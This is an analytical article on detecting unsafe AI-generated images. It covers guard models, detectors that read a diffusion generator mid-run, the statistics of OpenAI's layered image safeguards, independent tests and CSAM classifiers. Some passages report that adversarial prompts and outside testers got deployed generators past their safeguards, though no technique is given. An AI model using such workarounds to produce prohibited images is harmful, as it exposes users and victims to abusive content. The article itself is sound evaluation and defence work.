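In a guard model, an image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A language model processes these vectors along with a policy and a question in text, then assigns a probability to each possible next word, as any language model does. The prompt for Google's ShieldGemma 2, which has 4 billion parameters, contains a one-sentence policy and an instruction to begin the answer with "Yes" or "No".

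The user can read off the answer or turn the probabilities into a score and set a threshold. The ShieldGemma Team (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, gives a formula that amounts to

score = (Y^(1/T) + α) / (Y^(1/T) + N^(1/T) + 2α)

Y and N are the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and T and α are settings. Suppose Y is 0.60 and N is 0.30, with the rest spread over other words. With T = 1 and α = 0, the score is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. Raising T to 2 gives 0.59, while keeping T at 1 and raising α to 0.1 gives 0.64. Raising either setting moves the score towards one half, which makes the model look less confident but doesn't change which answer scores higher.

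Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, judges content against a fixed list of harms. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had to override the model's standard procedure to test it on the rules of the social network Bluesky. Shieldstral, a smaller guard, accepts any policy as text because Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues trained it on yes-or-no questions about many different policies (*Shieldstral*, 2026). The Bluesky study needed only to ask it ten questions to cover the network's ten harm labels.

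#### Where the labels come from

Training a guard model requires many labelled images, and labelling them is unpleasant and expensive. In *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), human experts gave each image a safety rating, a category and a written reason. The labels were good, but the dataset was small, at about 5,000 examples.

Google used models for nearly all the work of building ShieldGemma's training data. Software combined topics, places, contexts and styles into prompts, and Google's Imagen generated about 10,000 pictures for each of three policies, on sexual, dangerous and violent content. Google added 120,000 web images whose captions a text classifier had flagged as suspicious, and used Gemini 2 Flash to label the training images. To get more borderline cases, it also generated pictures from prompts that an older guard model and a larger Gemini-based rater classified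 differently. These pictures raised F1 by two to three points for dangerous and violent content but made no difference for sexual content.

To train SafeVision, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) filtered 400 million web images with a small classifier, then used four vision-language models to check whether each remaining image belonged to its category. They kept an image only if all four agreed that it did. They wrote six different questions and answers for each image, because a model trained on one repeated question tends to lose its ability to do other tasks. After each round of training, GPT-4o examined the mistakes and added missing categories to the policy, and a vote among several models, including SafeVision, removed doubtful images. They gave SafeVision's vote more weight in later rounds.

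Keeping only the images with unanimous votes gives clean labels but removes the ones that are hard to judge, so a model trained and tested on the rest will look better than it is. SafeVision's results suggest some of this effect. Its accuracy was 92.0% against GPT-4o's 83.4% on test images that came out of the same filtering, but 71.4% against 70.3% on UnsafeBench, which people had labelled. However, SafeVision kept a large lead, 91.3% to 75.8%, on a second set of 2,863 images that the researchers collected and labelled by hand.

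#### Reasons, and categories missing from the list

SafeVision can return a label alone or with an explanation, depending on the prompt. It can also apply a new category from a definition and a few written examples, without new images; four examples worked best. The 8-billion-parameter version handled eight new categories, such as gambling and cults, about as well as general vision-language models did. The 2-billion-parameter version mostly kept to the categories it was trained on.

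ProGuard can also suggest a category that nobody has listed. Its developers, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), collected 87,000 examples, about a third of them images alone, from ten datasets and had three models assign categories to the unsafe ones. They kept a label if at least two models agreed. In a sample of 300, people agreed with more than 90% of the labels.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. During training they removed categories from the list at random. If the right category was still there, the model earned half a point for recognising that and another half for picking it. If the category was gone, the model earned half a point for noticing and up to another half for proposing a name close in meaning to the missing one. For example, given an image of animal cruelty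 and a list without that category, the model should propose something like "cruelty to animals".

ProGuard detected missing categories more reliably than the general models. Its F1 on its own test images was 57.6, compared with 48.4 for GPT-4o mini and 15.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tended to force images into a category on the list. ProGuard was poor at naming the missing categories, and its names averaged 18.8 out of 100 on those images and 6.0 on LlavaGuard's. Suggestions of that quality may help someone revise a policy, but an operator could hardly rely on them to block images.

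ProGuard had an F1 score of 74.3 when classifying LlavaGuard's images as safe or unsafe, about the same as GPT-4o mini. Llama Guard 4 scored 55.0, and its predecessor, Llama Guard 3 Vision, scored zero. Yu and colleagues attribute such low scores to training data that is mostly text.

### Reading the generator before the image is finished

All of the detectors above require an image as input. But a diffusion model computes a good deal of information about the final image in its first steps, and a company that runs its own generator can use it to check for unsafe content before the image is finished.

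The detector in *InGuard* works from a forecast of the finished image. In the generators it covers, time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished), and at each step the network predicts a velocity v, meaning the direction and speed at which the current state x should change. If the velocity stayed constant for the rest of the way, the result would be

estimate = x + (1 − t) × v

If one of the numbers in x is 0.5 at t = 0.4 and its velocity is 1, the forecast for that number is 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1. The generator has to compute v anyway, so the forecast adds almost no computation. A classifier with 89 million parameters then checks the forecast, in compressed form, for pornography, gore and five cartoon characters. At the chosen step, which was at or slightly before the halfway point, its F1 was 0.3 to 1.7 points below that of a similar classifier working on the finished picture.

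Many diffusion models run their network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it, and use the difference to push the image towards the prompt. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to detect unsafe images. It measures the difference inside one layer of the network at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, calculates an average and a typical size for each channel of the layer, and passes these numbers to a linear classifier. The method needed only 144 examples of the harm and 256 harmless ones for each generator and type of harm.

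With its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, this method caught between 92% and 96% of unsafe prompts on five generators, averaged over nudity and violence. It beat six other methods in 37 of 40 comparisons. The catch rates count unsafe prompts whether or not the resulting image would have broken a rule, so they are not comparable with recall on images. On harmless prompts written to resemble forbidden ones, the method wrongly stopped 5.3% on one generator and 8.3% on another. Even a 5% false-positive rate would be far too high for a large general service.

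Stopping a request early saves 50–56% of its denoising steps with InGuard, and 61–72% of its running time with the method of Li, Wu and colleagues. The check in the worked example at the start blocked only about 0.11% of all images, so halving the work on those would save roughly 0.05% of the total, but the detector would have to run on every request. The saving matters for a service that attracts a lot of abuse. For an ordinary service, a better reason to use InGuard is that the complete system blocked or altered 2.6–4.5% of benign requests, compared with about 10% for the conventional guardrail.

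Each of these detectors also works with only one generator, so developers must train a new version for every model. The second method needs a separate version for each type of harm as well. Neither can check an uploaded photo or a picture from another company's system, because the internal states are not available. As designed, they also don't work on autoregressive generators, which have no denoising steps. A company that uses one of them will probably still want a classifier for finished images.

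### Speed, false positives and a newer kind of harmful image

In tests by Xu and colleagues, NudeNet took 0.034 seconds per image, Microsoft's commercial service 0.211 and GPT-4o about 5. SafeVision, a guard model, took 0.065 seconds for a label and 0.313 for a label with an explanation, so guard models need not be slower than conventional classifiers. At OpenAI's volume of 6,600 images a second, a 0.065-second check would have about 430 images in progress at any moment, and a 5-second check about 33,000.

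Their accuracy figures on single-harm datasets are less informative. NudeNet, which looks only for nudity, scored exactly zero on a set of weapon pictures. It would have classified any safe images correctly, so the set evidently contains only unsafe ones, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on it.

Counting false positives can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. On Google's own test images for violence, GPT-4o mini caught every violating image and ShieldGemma 2 caught 90.4%, but GPT-4o mini's precision was 40.2%, compared with 80.3% for ShieldGemma 2. Since 32% of the test images violated the policy, these figures imply that GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged about 70% of the acceptable images and ShieldGemma 2 about 10%.

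Current generators can draw convincing diagrams, forms and screenshots, so an image can look harmless but be dangerous because of what people can do with it. Examples include a forged record and a cheerful cartoon poster that gives unsafe advice about medicines. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, tested detectors on 500 such images, which people had confirmed to be harmful, and on 200 benign images of the same types.

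| Detector (image only, unless noted) | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4, with the prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with a general policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with separate questions | 80.4% | 0% |
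| GPT-5.4 with separate questions | 90.8% | 0% |

On this test, ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and benign images at almost the same rate, so its verdicts did not help tell them apart. This is consistent with Google's statement that the model does not cover harm arising from the combination of a picture and the text in it. Llama Guard 4 caught three times as many images when it also received the prompt, which often makes the purpose clear.

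The last two rows use a method that Zhu and colleagues designed. A general model checks separately whether the relevant content is present, whether it could do real harm, and whether the image contributes to that harm. It then checks whether something in the picture, such as a clear warning, makes it harmless. This takes 1.57 model calls per image on average. The gain of about 30 points came without any retraining, so both models could evidently already recognize what was in the pictures but had not been given the right questions. However, the same team wrote the questions and chose the types of harm in the test, so the method may do less well on harms they did not consider. There were no false alarms on 200 benign images, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

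## Testing a whole safety system, layer by layer

A deployed image service runs several checks one after another, and the user sees a violating picture only if all of them fail. One detector's recall is therefore not enough to calculate how often that happens. OpenAI's system cards for its 2026 image models give figures for the whole sequence. These figures call for some caution because OpenAI tested its own product with its own prompts and grader. But the card for Images 2.0, published in April, includes enough raw counts for readers to redo OpenAI's calculations and extend them.

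### The order of the checks

A request to Images 2.0 goes through four stages, as OpenAI describes them:

1. Text classifiers read the request. If they judge that it breaks the policy, the system refuses and the generator never receives it.
2. A "safety reasoning model", which takes text and images and which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, reads everything that is about to go into the generator, including any uploaded pictures. It can stop the process here.
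3. The generator makes the picture. It may turn a bad request into an acceptable image on its own.
4. The safety reasoning model examines the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes a similar arrangement for its video generator, in which classifiers check prompts, video frames and audio transcripts.

For Images 2.5, released in September, OpenAI replaced the text classifiers with language model checks and added a joint analysis of the request and the uploaded picture. The joint analysis is meant to catch malicious edits, which checking the request or the picture alone can miss.

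### Scoring both layers on the same pictures

In normal operation, the image layer checks only pictures whose requests passed the prompt layer, so its results would not measure how well it handles the rest. OpenAI avoided this by generating pictures even for requests the prompt layer would have blocked, then determining whether each layer would have caught each violating picture.

In instant mode, the ordinary fast setting, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce violations. A grader model judged each image ten times, and the consensus of those judgements identified 685 violations (22.0%). Any mistakes the grader made carry over into the figures that follow. The image layer caught 598 of the 685 violations (87.3% recall), and the prompt layer caught 529 (77.2%). At least one layer caught 658 (96.1%), and both missed the other 27.

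Adding 598 and 529 double-counts the images that both layers caught, so the number of those images is 598 + 529 − 658 = 469.

| | Prompt layer catches | Prompt layer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer catches | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer misses | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

In the live product, the prompt layer acts first, so only 156 of these violations would reach the image layer, the final check. The image layer catches 129 of them, a recall of about 83%, compared with 87.3% on the full set.

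OpenAI's summary figure is "safe output", the share of all images that were either acceptable or blocked, which was 99.1%. That number depends heavily on the choice of prompts, since 78% of the images were acceptable before any check. If OpenAI had added another 3,112 prompts that produced only acceptable images, the unsafe share would have halved, even though the same 27 unsafe images got through. The figure is therefore mainly useful for comparing two systems on the same prompts.

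This rate doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, because few people write prompts like these. If one request in 1,000 were like this (a pure guess), about 35,000 violating images a week would reach users.

### Misses that overlap

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks can underestimate how often both fail. The image layer missed 12.7% of the violations and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If the misses were independent, both layers would miss 0.127 × 0.228, or 2.9%, which is about 20 images. They actually both missed 27 images, or 3.9%. The violations that the image layer missed were also harder for the prompt layer, which missed 31% of them, compared with 22% of those the image layer caught.

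The excess is only seven images, though. A standard test of independence gives a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on the version used, so chance could plausibly explain it. In thinking mode, where the model reasons and uses tools before it draws, OpenAI counted 58 joint misses, and 56 would be expected if the misses were independent. The overlap in these data is probably real but small.

We should expect some overlap in what two layers miss, even when they work in completely different ways, because some kinds of violation are harder to catch than others. Suppose a test contains two equally common kinds, and each layer misses 5% of the first and 35% of the second, with independent misses within each kind. Both layers then miss 0.25% of the first kind and 12.25% of the second, an average of 6.25%. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 20% would give only 4%. An unclear rule has a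 similar effect, since both layers apply the same policy.

An extra check's recall when measured alone doesn't reliably predict how much it will add to the system. OpenAI's prompt layer catches 77.2% of violations on its own, but adding it to the image layer raises the combined recall by only 8.8 percentage points. A third check with 80% recall might catch 22 of the 27 images that the first two layers miss, or none of them.

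### Why recall falls when the generator gets safer

Thinking mode barely changed the share of all images that were violating and missed (0.84% against 0.87%), even though combined recall was lower, at 87.5%, down from 96.1%. The prompt layer caught only 47.8% of the violations.

The difference comes from the generator, which turns more of the bad requests into acceptable images in thinking mode. The first run of the prompts produced so few violations that OpenAI ran them again. Of the 6,944 images in total, 464 (6.7%) were violating. Converting the counts to rates shows which violations disappeared.

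| Violating images per 1,000 generated | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers catch | 151 | 25 |
| Only the image layer catches | 41 | 26 |
| Only the prompt layer catches | 19 | 7 |
| Neither catches | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| All violating images | 220 | 67 |

Thinking mode eliminated about five-sixths of the violations that both layers would have caught anyway, and hardly any of those that both would have missed. Obviously bad requests are easy for a classifier to refuse and for a well-trained generator to recognise and defuse. The remaining violations are fewer and harder to catch, so recall falls even if the checks themselves are no worse.

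If the training had removed easy and hard violations at the same rate, recall would have stayed at 96.1%, and missed violations would have made up about 0.26% of all images, a third of the actual share.

The counts are too small to show that the two modes are equally safe. From sampling error alone, the true rate of missed violations in thinking mode could be anywhere from about 40% lower than in instant mode to 50% higher. The real uncertainty is larger, because running the same prompts again doesn't test new kinds of attack.

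The safer generator still has advantages. A user may get an acceptable picture where instant mode would have returned a refusal, and the service wastes less computation on pictures it then blocks. Fewer violating pictures would also reach users if the checks failed.

Recall is the wrong figure for comparing companies whose generators differ. If a generator made only one violating picture in a million and the company's checks missed it, their recall would be zero.

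### Images 2.5, and how little a small test can prove

OpenAI compared two versions of the Images 2.5 generator, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. Each prompt led to a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The unsafe outcome occurred for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0.

The table shows the results for Sunburst by policy area. The last column is the blocked share divided by the sum of the blocked and shown shares. This equals recall if every blocked request would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture, as OpenAI's label "unsafe generation blocked" suggests.

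| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
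| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

The system relies on different defences in different areas. It blocked nearly nine in ten sexual requests, while nine in ten political requests produced a picture the grader considered acceptable. It was weakest on wrongdoing, where roughly one in five unsafe pictures got through. Guard models had similar trouble with forged records and bad medical advice.

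OpenAI marks both "safe picture" and "blocked" as better when higher. But the three outcomes add up to 100%, so when few unsafe pictures get through, a rise in one of these two columns nearly always means a fall in the other. On violent prompts, for example, Flare produced a safe picture 85.9% of the time and blocked 12.2%, compared with 81.6% and 16.5% for Images 2.0. Implied recall therefore dropped from about 90% for Images 2.0 to 86% for Flare, even though both showed unsafe pictures 1.93% of the time.

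#### Are the new versions safer?

The new versions produced safe pictures more often overall, and the difference was statistically significant. The share of unsafe pictures shown fell from 1.64% to 1.09%, but this could be due to chance, since the differences in unsafe pictures shown were not significant overall or in any policy area.

OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which suits this design because all the models received the same prompts. The test ignores prompts on which two models had the same outcome. If the models are equally safe, each remaining prompt is like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either model. If all k of them favour the new model, the two-sided p-value is

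p = 2 × (1/2)^k

Five such prompts give a p-value of 0.063, and six give 0.031. So a drop from five unsafe pictures to none would not be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. When failures are this rare, a test needs many prompts to detect even a large improvement.

OpenAI also did not adjust for the number of comparisons. There are 60 (two models, three outcomes, and nine policy areas plus the total), so about three would be significant by chance if nothing had changed. Twelve were, which is more than chance would normally produce, but the safe and blocked columns largely mirror each other, so they should not count as separate evidence.

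#### Zero failures out of 39

Sunburst and Flare showed no unsafe pictures for extremist prompts. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but it was most likely 39, because every percentage in that row is a multiple of 1/39. For instance, the 2.56% for Images 2.0 is 1/39, and the 15.4% blocked for Sunburst is 6/39.

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

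p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 39 this gives an upper bound of 7.4%. A system that failed on one extremist prompt in 14 would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. (If there were 78 prompts, which would also fit the percentages, the bound would be 3.8%.) Images 2.0 failed once, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The row provides almost no evidence that the new versions handle extremism better.

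For large n, the formula is close to 3/n. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure, and showing 0.1% takes 2,995. These bounds apply only to prompts like the ones in the test, so adding more of them doesn't help if the test leaves out a type of attack.

#### Two scores for one model

Images 2.0 had 1.64% unsafe output in the September card and 0.87% in its own card, in instant mode. OpenAI does not explain the difference. It may have used harder prompts, changed the grader, tested another mode, or altered the safeguards in between. The difference is larger than the improvement the September card reports, so readers should compare versions only within one card. OpenAI's listing, *Deployment safety*, also includes a card for Images 2.6, which came out on 4 November. The figures here describe the two versions before it.

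#### The check on biological images

OpenAI has published much less about its check on images that could help someone make dangerous substances. It tested the safety reasoning model on 772 such images and reports that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its text-based system. It doesn't give either figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the results are good. A sample of 772 would have been large enough to estimate recall to within about 3.5 percentage points.

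With Images 2.5, OpenAI also changed how it tests whether the generator has enough knowledge to be dangerous. It took existing language-model questions on biology and cyberattacks, had the generator draw a picture containing its working and a final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither version reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability, but OpenAI kept the strict safeguards for biology. The method is clever, but it measures knowledge that can be written down. A clear diagram of a procedure might help a novice in ways that a written answer does not, and the bioweapons expert's concern in April was about infographics.

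### Harmless requests that the system refuses

A system that refused every request would never show an unsafe picture, so a test must also include harmless requests and count how many the system blocks. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report this number.

The adversarial test cannot show how often the system blocks harmless requests. In instant mode, 2,427 of the 3,112 images were acceptable, and OpenAI could have reported how many of those its layers would have blocked. But their prompts asked for violations, and few people would object if the system refused them. A proper test needs two other sets of requests: a sample of ordinary traffic, to estimate how many people the system inconveniences, and harmless requests close to a forbidden category, to find which ones it wrongly blocks. A single rate calculated across both sets would be hard to interpret.

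*API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a request that belongs in the second set. A developer asked the image model for a scene from a television workout show, with two women in goth make-up, black leotards and platform boots. The system blocked the result as sexual at the output stage, although the developer had set moderation to "low". According to the post's title, the same request always succeeds in ChatGPT. A single complaint can't establish a refusal rate, but if the developer is right, OpenAI's safeguards differ between two of its products, and a refusal rate measured on one would not hold for the other.

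Each additional layer can only add to the wrongful blocks. If the prompt layer and the image layer each wrongly stop 1% of harmless requests, the whole system stops between 1%, if they always stop the same ones, and 2%, if they never do. At 4 billion images a week, that is a difference of 40 million images. It is therefore better for the layers to wrongly block the same requests but miss different violations. In the instant-mode test, the prompt layer caught 60 violations that the image layer would have let through. Whether that was worth it depends on how many harmless requests the prompt layer refused, and that figure is missing.

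Counting refusals also misses pictures that leave out part of what the user asked for, and such pictures become more common as generators learn to tone requests down. A history teacher who asks for a First World War field hospital may get a clean, bloodless ward. The system has refused nothing and the picture breaks no rule, so a test can find the error only by comparing the picture with the request.

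### Tests by people outside the company

An independent test avoids the problem of a company choosing its own prompts, but its results are seldom comparable with the company's. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial image generators in January 2026, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. They used openly toxic prompts from T2ISafety in eight categories, including disturbing and hateful content, illegal activities and intellectual property violations. They also ran an adversarial test, with prompts built by published methods for getting around safeguards, and a compliance test based on an AI governance standard.

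| Share of safe results | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| T2ISafety prompts | 60.00% | 47.94% |
| Adversarial prompts | 54.00% | 19.67% |
| Compliance with the governance standard | 65.59% | 57.53% |

The T2ISafety figures are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. On their project page, Ma and colleagues give different figures for the same benchmark, 52% and 40%, and don't explain the difference. The ranking and the 12-point gap are the same in both versions, so the comparison between the generators is more trustworthy than either generator's percentage.

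The 60% and OpenAI's 99% don't show that OpenAI's system is far safer, because the prompts, the grader and, above all, the rules were different. T2ISafety counts a recognisable cartoon character as a violation, and the compliance test includes political subversion, which both generators often failed to recognise. A company whose policy permits such pictures would count the same results as safe. Ma and colleagues did not test OpenAI's image generator, so there are no results on a shared set of prompts to compare.

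The two generators also failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro often altered a harmful request and drew something milder, much as OpenAI's thinking mode does. Seedream refused more often, but when a request got past its filters, it tended to draw the full toxic content. Ma and colleagues call this pattern "block-or-leak". Nano Banana Pro's failures were both less frequent and less toxic, so a safe rate, which weights all failures equally, understates the difference between the two.

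Outside testers got deployed systems to produce prohibited images in June 2026 (Capital FM, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*) and again in October (gen-ai.news, *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes*, 2026). These news reports show that the safeguards can still be beaten, but they give no failure rates.

Such successes are consistent with a miss rate of about 1%. Someone who tried 100 different prompts like OpenAI's, each with a 0.87% chance of getting through, would have a 58% chance of getting at least one violating picture. People who look for weaknesses also build on what works, so their chances improve with practice. Because a per-prompt rate measures resistance to only a single attempt, a company facing persistent users has to look at the whole series of attempts. For biological risks, OpenAI does this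 through automated and human review of past conversations, and it suspends some of the accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

A fixed set of prompts can also leave out things that people try. Between 0.35% and 1.06% of OpenAI's political prompts led to an unsafe image, depending on the model. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reports that ChatGPT's new image generator readily makes fake front pages of real newspapers, with false stories about European leaders. Both can be true if OpenAI's set contains few such requests, or if its grader marks such pages as acceptable.

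## Testing for material that testers may not possess

OpenAI tested its image checks by generating violating images and counting how many the checks caught. A developer generally can't do this for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because the test would create the material. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, and the children in it suffer again each time someone views it, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Developers therefore have the least evidence about how well their safeguards catch CSAM, even though missing it is the most serious failure.

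The law restricts testing a generator more than testing a detector. A detector can be tested on existing images, which a few organisations hold lawfully, but testing a generator means trying to make new ones.

### Matching known images

Hash matching finds copies of images that someone has already verified. It works in three steps:

1. An analyst confirms that an image is CSAM, computes a short numerical fingerprint of it, called a perceptual hash, and adds the fingerprint to a shared list.
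2. An online service computes the same kind of fingerprint for each image that users upload.
3. If an upload's fingerprint is close enough to one on the list, the service flags the image.

The service needs only the list of fingerprints, so it never has to hold the original images. In the US, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that receives companies' reports of child sexual abuse material, supplies such lists. The fingerprints still match after someone resizes or compresses a file, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*.

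PDQ, a free method from Meta for matching pictures, shrinks each picture to a small grey grid and measures 256 coarse patterns of light and dark. It writes 1 for each pattern whose value is above the median and 0 for the others. Compressing a picture changes only a few of the 256 digits, while two unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128. A common rule is to declare a match when at most 31 digits differ, so unrelated pictures are very unlikely to match.

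A newly generated image has no fingerprint on any list. NCMEC also keeps a list for AI-generated material, but it catches only copies of images already found, and a generator can make a different image for every request. The lists miss new photographs of abuse for the same reason. These photographs are still the larger problem, since AI-generated images make up a small share of all CSAM, according to Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026).

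### Classifiers for images nobody has catalogued

To catch new images, a service needs a classifier that estimates from the content whether a picture is CSAM. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build one. Some developers train directly on confirmed CSAM, which they can do only with the help of an organisation that is allowed to hold it. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator and flag pictures that appear to show a naked minor. This indirect, or proxy, method needs no illegal training data.

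The indirect method misses abuse images in which the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. Suppose these make up 20% of the material, and that on the other 80% the nudity detector and the age estimator are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other. Together they would catch 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of that 80%, or about 65% of all the material. A developer who tested the detector on adult pornography and the estimator on ordinary portraits, both of which are usually legal, would measure 90% for each and would not see that the combination misses about 35% of abuse images.

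Buyers often can't find out which method a product uses. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, and nearly all platforms that disclose an outside supplier list Google or the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. OpenAI was using Thorn's classifier on uploads in September 2025. A version that Thorn offers with the moderation company Hive converts each file into an embedding, deletes the file, and classifies the embedding, so that Hive stores no CSAM, according to Hive's *CSAM Detection*.

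### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released its own CSAM image classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it performs and where it fails. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that this is the first model card for any CSAM classifier. The classifier is free, but OpenAI provides it only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

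NCMEC helped OpenAI design the classifier and let the company train and evaluate the model on data from past cases, under controlled access. The arrangement provides real examples and expert labels, which a proxy test lacks, but outsiders can't rerun the evaluation.

The classifier scores how likely an image is to be CSAM and gives a separate signal for whether it may be AI-generated. Reviewers can use that signal to decide what to look at first, since a photograph may show a child who is in danger now. Some AI-generated images are altered photographs of real children, so the signal doesn't rule out that a real child is involved.

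#### Why the offline and online results differ

In an offline evaluation, a developer runs the classifier on labelled images held out of training and uses the labels to compute both recall and precision. In an online evaluation, the classifier runs on real uploads and people review the images it flags. This measures precision on real traffic but not recall, because nobody reviews the unflagged images.

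OpenAI's card explains that precision can differ greatly between a labelled test set and real uploads. The main reason is that the base rate of CSAM is usually far lower among real uploads. Real uploads may also include more innocent pictures that are easily mistaken for abuse, such as family beach photos. No service can look up its base rate, because hotline statistics depend on how much companies detect and report, as ROOST points out.

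For its main online result, OpenAI compared its new classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. It estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also reports that a flagged image is about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first estimate, since 1/0.52 is about 1.92.

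For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520, including the same 200. Precision would rise from 20% to 38%, and false alarms would drop from 800 to 320. Reviewers would save time and look at fewer innocent users' private pictures.

The comparison implies that at least about half of the old tool's flags were false alarms. The 520 remaining flags must include nearly as many abusive images as the original 1,000 did, so the old tool's precision cannot have been much above 52%. The new tool's precision could still be low. If the old tool's was 5%, the new tool's would be just under 10%.

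Finding "about the same number" also doesn't show that either tool finds most of the abuse. The overlap between their results would help estimate how much they miss. If each tool found 100 abusive images and 80 were the same, a standard estimate of the total would be 100 × 100/80, or 125. By that estimate, the tools together would have found 120 images and missed 5. But if both tend to miss the same kind of image, the true number of misses is higher.

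#### The partner tests

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and each reported a different measure:

- fal, which hosts image and video generators, had reviewers check the flags with high confidence scores. They confirmed 72% as CSAM that was not already known. This is close to a precision figure, but only for the images the classifier was surest about.
- At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. A company may ban someone for material that is not CSAM, or decide against a ban for other reasons, so this is only a rough guide to precision.
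- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. That is recall, for one type of material.

The 72% isn't evidence that the classifier worked better at fal than at invideo AI, because the thresholds, users and definitions of success differed. However, these tests are closer than OpenAI's ChatGPT comparison to the conditions at a company that runs a generator. The ChatGPT comparison used uploads, so it gives no direct evidence of how well the classifier would catch an image generator's output.

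OpenAI also cautions that a score alone can't establish that an image is abusive, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). Even a correct flag may implicate the wrong person. *One Law, Two Problems* (Wilde, 2026) reports that in 2024, specialist prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because criminals had hijacked innocent people's social media accounts and posted abuse material from them. A better classifier would not have prevented those referrals. A prosecutor had to read each case before dropping it, in an office where 13 prosecutors complete nearly 15,000 investigations a year.

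### Lower recall for images of Black children

OpenAI broke down its results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. The classifier therefore missed about 38.7% of images in the Black-tagged group and 9.7–15.5% in the others, which makes its miss rate 2.5 to 4 times as high for the Black-tagged group.

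The gaps are unlikely to be due to chance unless the group was very small. Even with only 100 images, sampling error would be about 10 percentage points either way, and the smallest gap is 23 points. An overall figure could easily have hidden a gap this large. For example, if a tenth of the test images had the Black tag and recall on the rest was 88%, overall recall would be 85%.

The cause is less clear. Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance and that OpenAI depends on data from other organisations. The images tagged "Black" might also differ in age, quality or type of abuse, which a breakdown by race alone would not show. Whatever the cause, if the test images resemble real cases, the classifier protects Black children less.

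Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless call the card an advance for child safety. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap but expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also think it reasonable to assume that rival classifiers have similar biases, although nobody can check because no other developer has published a card. The 61.3% is therefore not a reason to prefer a product with no published figure.

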